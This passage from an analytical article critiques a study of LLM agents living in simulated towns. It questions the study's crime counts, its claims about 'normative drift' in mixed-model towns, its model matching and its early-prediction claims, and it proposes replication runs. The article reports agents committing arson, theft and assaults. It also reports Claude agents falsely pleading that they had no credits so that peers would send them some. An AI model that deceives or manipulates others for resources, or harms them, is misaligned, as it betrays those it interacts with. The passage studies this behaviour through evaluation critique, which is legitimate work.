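Later releases haven't filled the gap. The paper promises logs for the representative runs only. In mid-June, the project's code repository, where Akkil and colleagues describe five towns and no repeats, still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon". (It also listed the research paper that way, so the page may have been out of date.)

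A second season was under way by early July, according to Journal du Net's interview *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). It can't serve as a repeat of the first. The repository's plan for it listed newer models, and Barkley's Bloomberg article *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026) describes seven worlds that ran for 16 days and included staged phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Barkley doesn't say how many times each world was run.

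### Why the crime counts are weaker evidence

The paper acknowledges that numbers varied between runs but doesn't report by how much, so nobody outside the company can tell whether another Gemini run might have had 600 crimes or 200.

The crime totals are also hard to compare because, even before considering chance, which town looks more criminal depends on how crime is measured. Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, so both averaged about 46 crimes a day. The rates per action were also close, at 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok. Grok's rate per living agent was probably higher than Gemini's, since its agents were dying off.

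The Claude town's count of zero crimes has the same limits, since even five runs without a crime would be compatible with crime in up to 45% of such towns. Akkil and colleagues also measured deception. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check every logged action for lies, and then compared its findings with the credit ledger and other records. The Claude town had 18 confirmed deceptions, more than any other town. Typically, an agent told the others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent one, while the ledger showed it still had some.

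Those 18 lies include repeats, because one false plea sent to five agents counts as five. Together with 11 messages from announced experiments in spreading false claims, they came from about six episodes. A second Claude run might easily have had two episodes or twelve, so the honesty ranking is no more reliable than the crime ranking.

### Agents in mixed company

The study's most interesting claim is that agents behave differently among other models. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that safety depends partly on the surrounding population. The paper compares the share of actions that were violations:

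| Model | In the mixed town | In its own town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 agents in the mixed town) | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok (3 agents) | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini (2 agents) | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude (2 agents) | 0.04% | 0% |

Each row compares one run with one other run, so no test that treats the run as the unit could find a significant difference. The result also depends on very few agents. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, or 91%. The two weren't independent, since according to Avaz they formed a romantic relationship and then burned buildings together. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, had a rate of 0.6%, against 7.8% for Flora and 3.1% for Mira. If Mira had offended at Flora's rate, Gemini's figure would have been about 7%, and the paper would have reported that mixed company made Gemini worse.

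Claude's increase comes from three actions out of 8,168, all by Kade on one day. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations. In its post, the company describes Claude-based agents, in the plural, as having adopted coercive tactics and says they may have learned unsafe norms from their peers.

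Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town, which is weak evidence of a change. At the mixed town's rate of 3 violations in 4,122 actions, we would expect 1.3 violations on average, and none at all about 26% of the time. This calculation assumes that violations are independent. The three in the mixed town came in one burst, so having none in the all-Claude town would be even less surprising.

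A fixed habit of retaliating against attackers could also explain Kade's behavior, and more simply than learned norms. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the all-Claude town, which had no arson, so an agent with that habit would have behaved as Kade did in both towns. Its behavior would depend on the agents around it, which is part of what the researchers claim and matters for safety, but its norms wouldn't have drifted.

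Grok's fall from 4.6% to 0.4% is much larger, and it's the best evidence that company matters. But Grok drove only three agents in the mixed town (Genome, Anvil and Blackbox) and ten in the Grok town, including Anchor, whose role description recommends "physical confrontations", and Flora, who started stealing within 90 minutes. A fairer comparison would use the same three agents in both towns. Blackbox threw the first punch in the Grok town and committed nine of the ten Grok violations in the mixed one, so the fall may depend largely on one agent.

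The proposed explanation is also too flexible. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a peaceful majority and Kade's lapse to violent neighbors, but Grok and Claude lived in the same town. Because the explanation fits improvement and decline equally well, testing it would require predicting in advance which agents will improve and which will get worse.

### 237 violations or 352 crimes

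The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations in the mixed town, which it describes as successful punches, thefts and arsons. The company's post gives 352 crimes for that town. The paper's "Viol." column seems to cover only violence, since its total of 158, plus 24 thefts and 55 arsons, makes 237.

Akkil and colleagues' repository lists intimidation as a crime, while the paper's definition leaves it out. This difference might explain part of the gap, but the 237 must already include at least one intimidation, because the paper's narrative identifies the one act of violence in Kade's row as an intimidation.

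Arson looks like a better lead. The breakdown gives Flora 28 arsons, but an appendix gives Flora 56, which is more than the breakdown has for the entire town. Adding the missing 28 brings the total to 265, still 87 short of 352. The published figures don't resolve the rest. (A third total, 600, comes from the model that checked every action. It is higher because that model also counted attempts, mentions and suspected lies.)

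The gap affects the finding about mixed company. If the 237 are all among the 352, then Flora and Mira committed between 61% and 94% of the crimes, depending on who committed the other 115. If Grok's agents committed all 115, which is unlikely, Grok's rate would be 5.5% and would show no improvement.

The paper and the post also differ on why crime in the mixed town leveled off after a steep rise. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior was saturated or that the agents had developed restraint. The post mentions that seven of the agents had died. Those deaths could have reduced crime without any change in the survivors' behavior, so a claim of restraint would need separate evidence, such as a falling crime rate per living agent.

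### Were the endings visible within a week?

Akkil and colleagues report that the towns diverged within the first week and that their final labels were "essentially fixed by then". They therefore think it looks feasible to predict long-term outcomes from early records. For two of the five towns, the labels were trivially fixed, because everyone there had died by the end of that week.

The only counts that the paper lists by date are those of the checking model, which run higher than the official ones. They give a mixed picture of the other three towns:

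| Town | Flagged actions by April 4 (day 7) | Projected total at the same pace | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 249 | 605 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 127 | 308 | 600 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The first week's counts ranked the towns correctly but greatly understated the total violations. In the mixed town, 162 of the 600 violations came on a single day, April 8. In the Claude town, the model flagged no deception until April 7, the tenth date on the list, so a week of monitoring would have missed all of it. Low crime didn't predict survival. The two towns with the least crime after a week were Claude's, with ten agents alive, and GPT-5-mini's, with none.

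The claim also has a logical problem. If every run of a model ends the same way, as the paper suggests, then knowing which model is running is enough to predict the ending, and a week of observation adds nothing. Early records would be useful if runs of the same model ended differently and the first week showed which way each was heading. We can't test that with one run per model, because there are no other runs of the same model to compare.

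### Cheaper models and one set of rules

To save money, the researchers used "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions instead of each company's best model. They describe the four as matched by cost and warn that stronger models may behave differently. The match is questionable because Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above Haiku, while the identifier for Grok's version ends in "non-reasoning", meaning that it answers without first working through a problem in writing. Claude's advantage may therefore come partly from Sonnet being a larger model than the others. That would still be a real difference between these four models, but it wouldn't show a difference between the companies that make them.

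All the towns also used the same constitution, roles and prompt. Given how much a change of format alone can alter cooperation, other wordings might produce a different ranking. To test this, an experimenter could remove punching from the list of ways to gain influence, or start everyone with six credits instead of three. The prompt did differ in one detail, because it told each agent which model powered its "brain". A model whose training data described its reputation might behave in line with it.

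### The runs that would settle the matter

The easiest step, which needs no new runs, would be for Emergence AI to publish one line for every run it has already made, including abandoned ones, with the dates, the number of survivors and the crimes by type. This would replace "several" with an exact number of runs and show how far the crime counts vary.

New experiments could then answer the remaining questions:

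| Question | Runs needed | What they would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Do the towns end differently? | 5 of each single-model town (20) | Any two models whose results don't overlap would differ significantly, even after correction for all six pairs |
| How often does each outcome occur? | 40 of each (160, including those 20) | An outcome that never occurred would have a rate below about 7% |
| Does company change behavior? | 40 each of two kinds of mixed town (80) | A rise from 5% to 30% in the share of towns where Claude's agents commit a crime would probably show up |
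| Do the results depend on the rules? | 4 runs per model under each of 10 other prompts and rule sets (160) | How often the ranking holds across that range |

Testing the effect of company requires the same agents to run on the same model in both settings. Claude would drive Kade and Lovely in every town, with eight Claude agents around them in one set of runs and eight Gemini agents in the other. In the second kind of mixed town, Genome, Anvil and Blackbox would stay on Grok, surrounded by Claude agents. The usual formula gives 33 runs per condition to detect a rise from 5% to 30%, but it underestimates the number needed when events are rare, so 40 runs would leave a margin.

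The experimenter would separate retaliation from learned norms by counting crimes against agents who had never harmed the offender. These crimes should be rare if Claude's agents only retaliate, and should become more common as the run goes on if the agents pick up their neighbors' habits.

The full program requires 400 runs. Since a run takes 15 real days, the experimenter could start them in eight batches of 50, with each single-model and mixed town equally represented in each batch, and finish in about four months. All models in a batch would then get the same news, although the news would differ between batches. The study would be expensive, since the five published runs averaged about 14,000 actions each, although towns that die early cost less. The 20-run version would already show whether the sharp contrast in survival recurs.

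The same runs could test whether a run's first week gives early warning of how it will end. The experimenter would write a forecasting rule using the first four batches, apply it to the first week of each run in the last four batches, and check whether it predicts the endings better than a forecast based only on which model was used.
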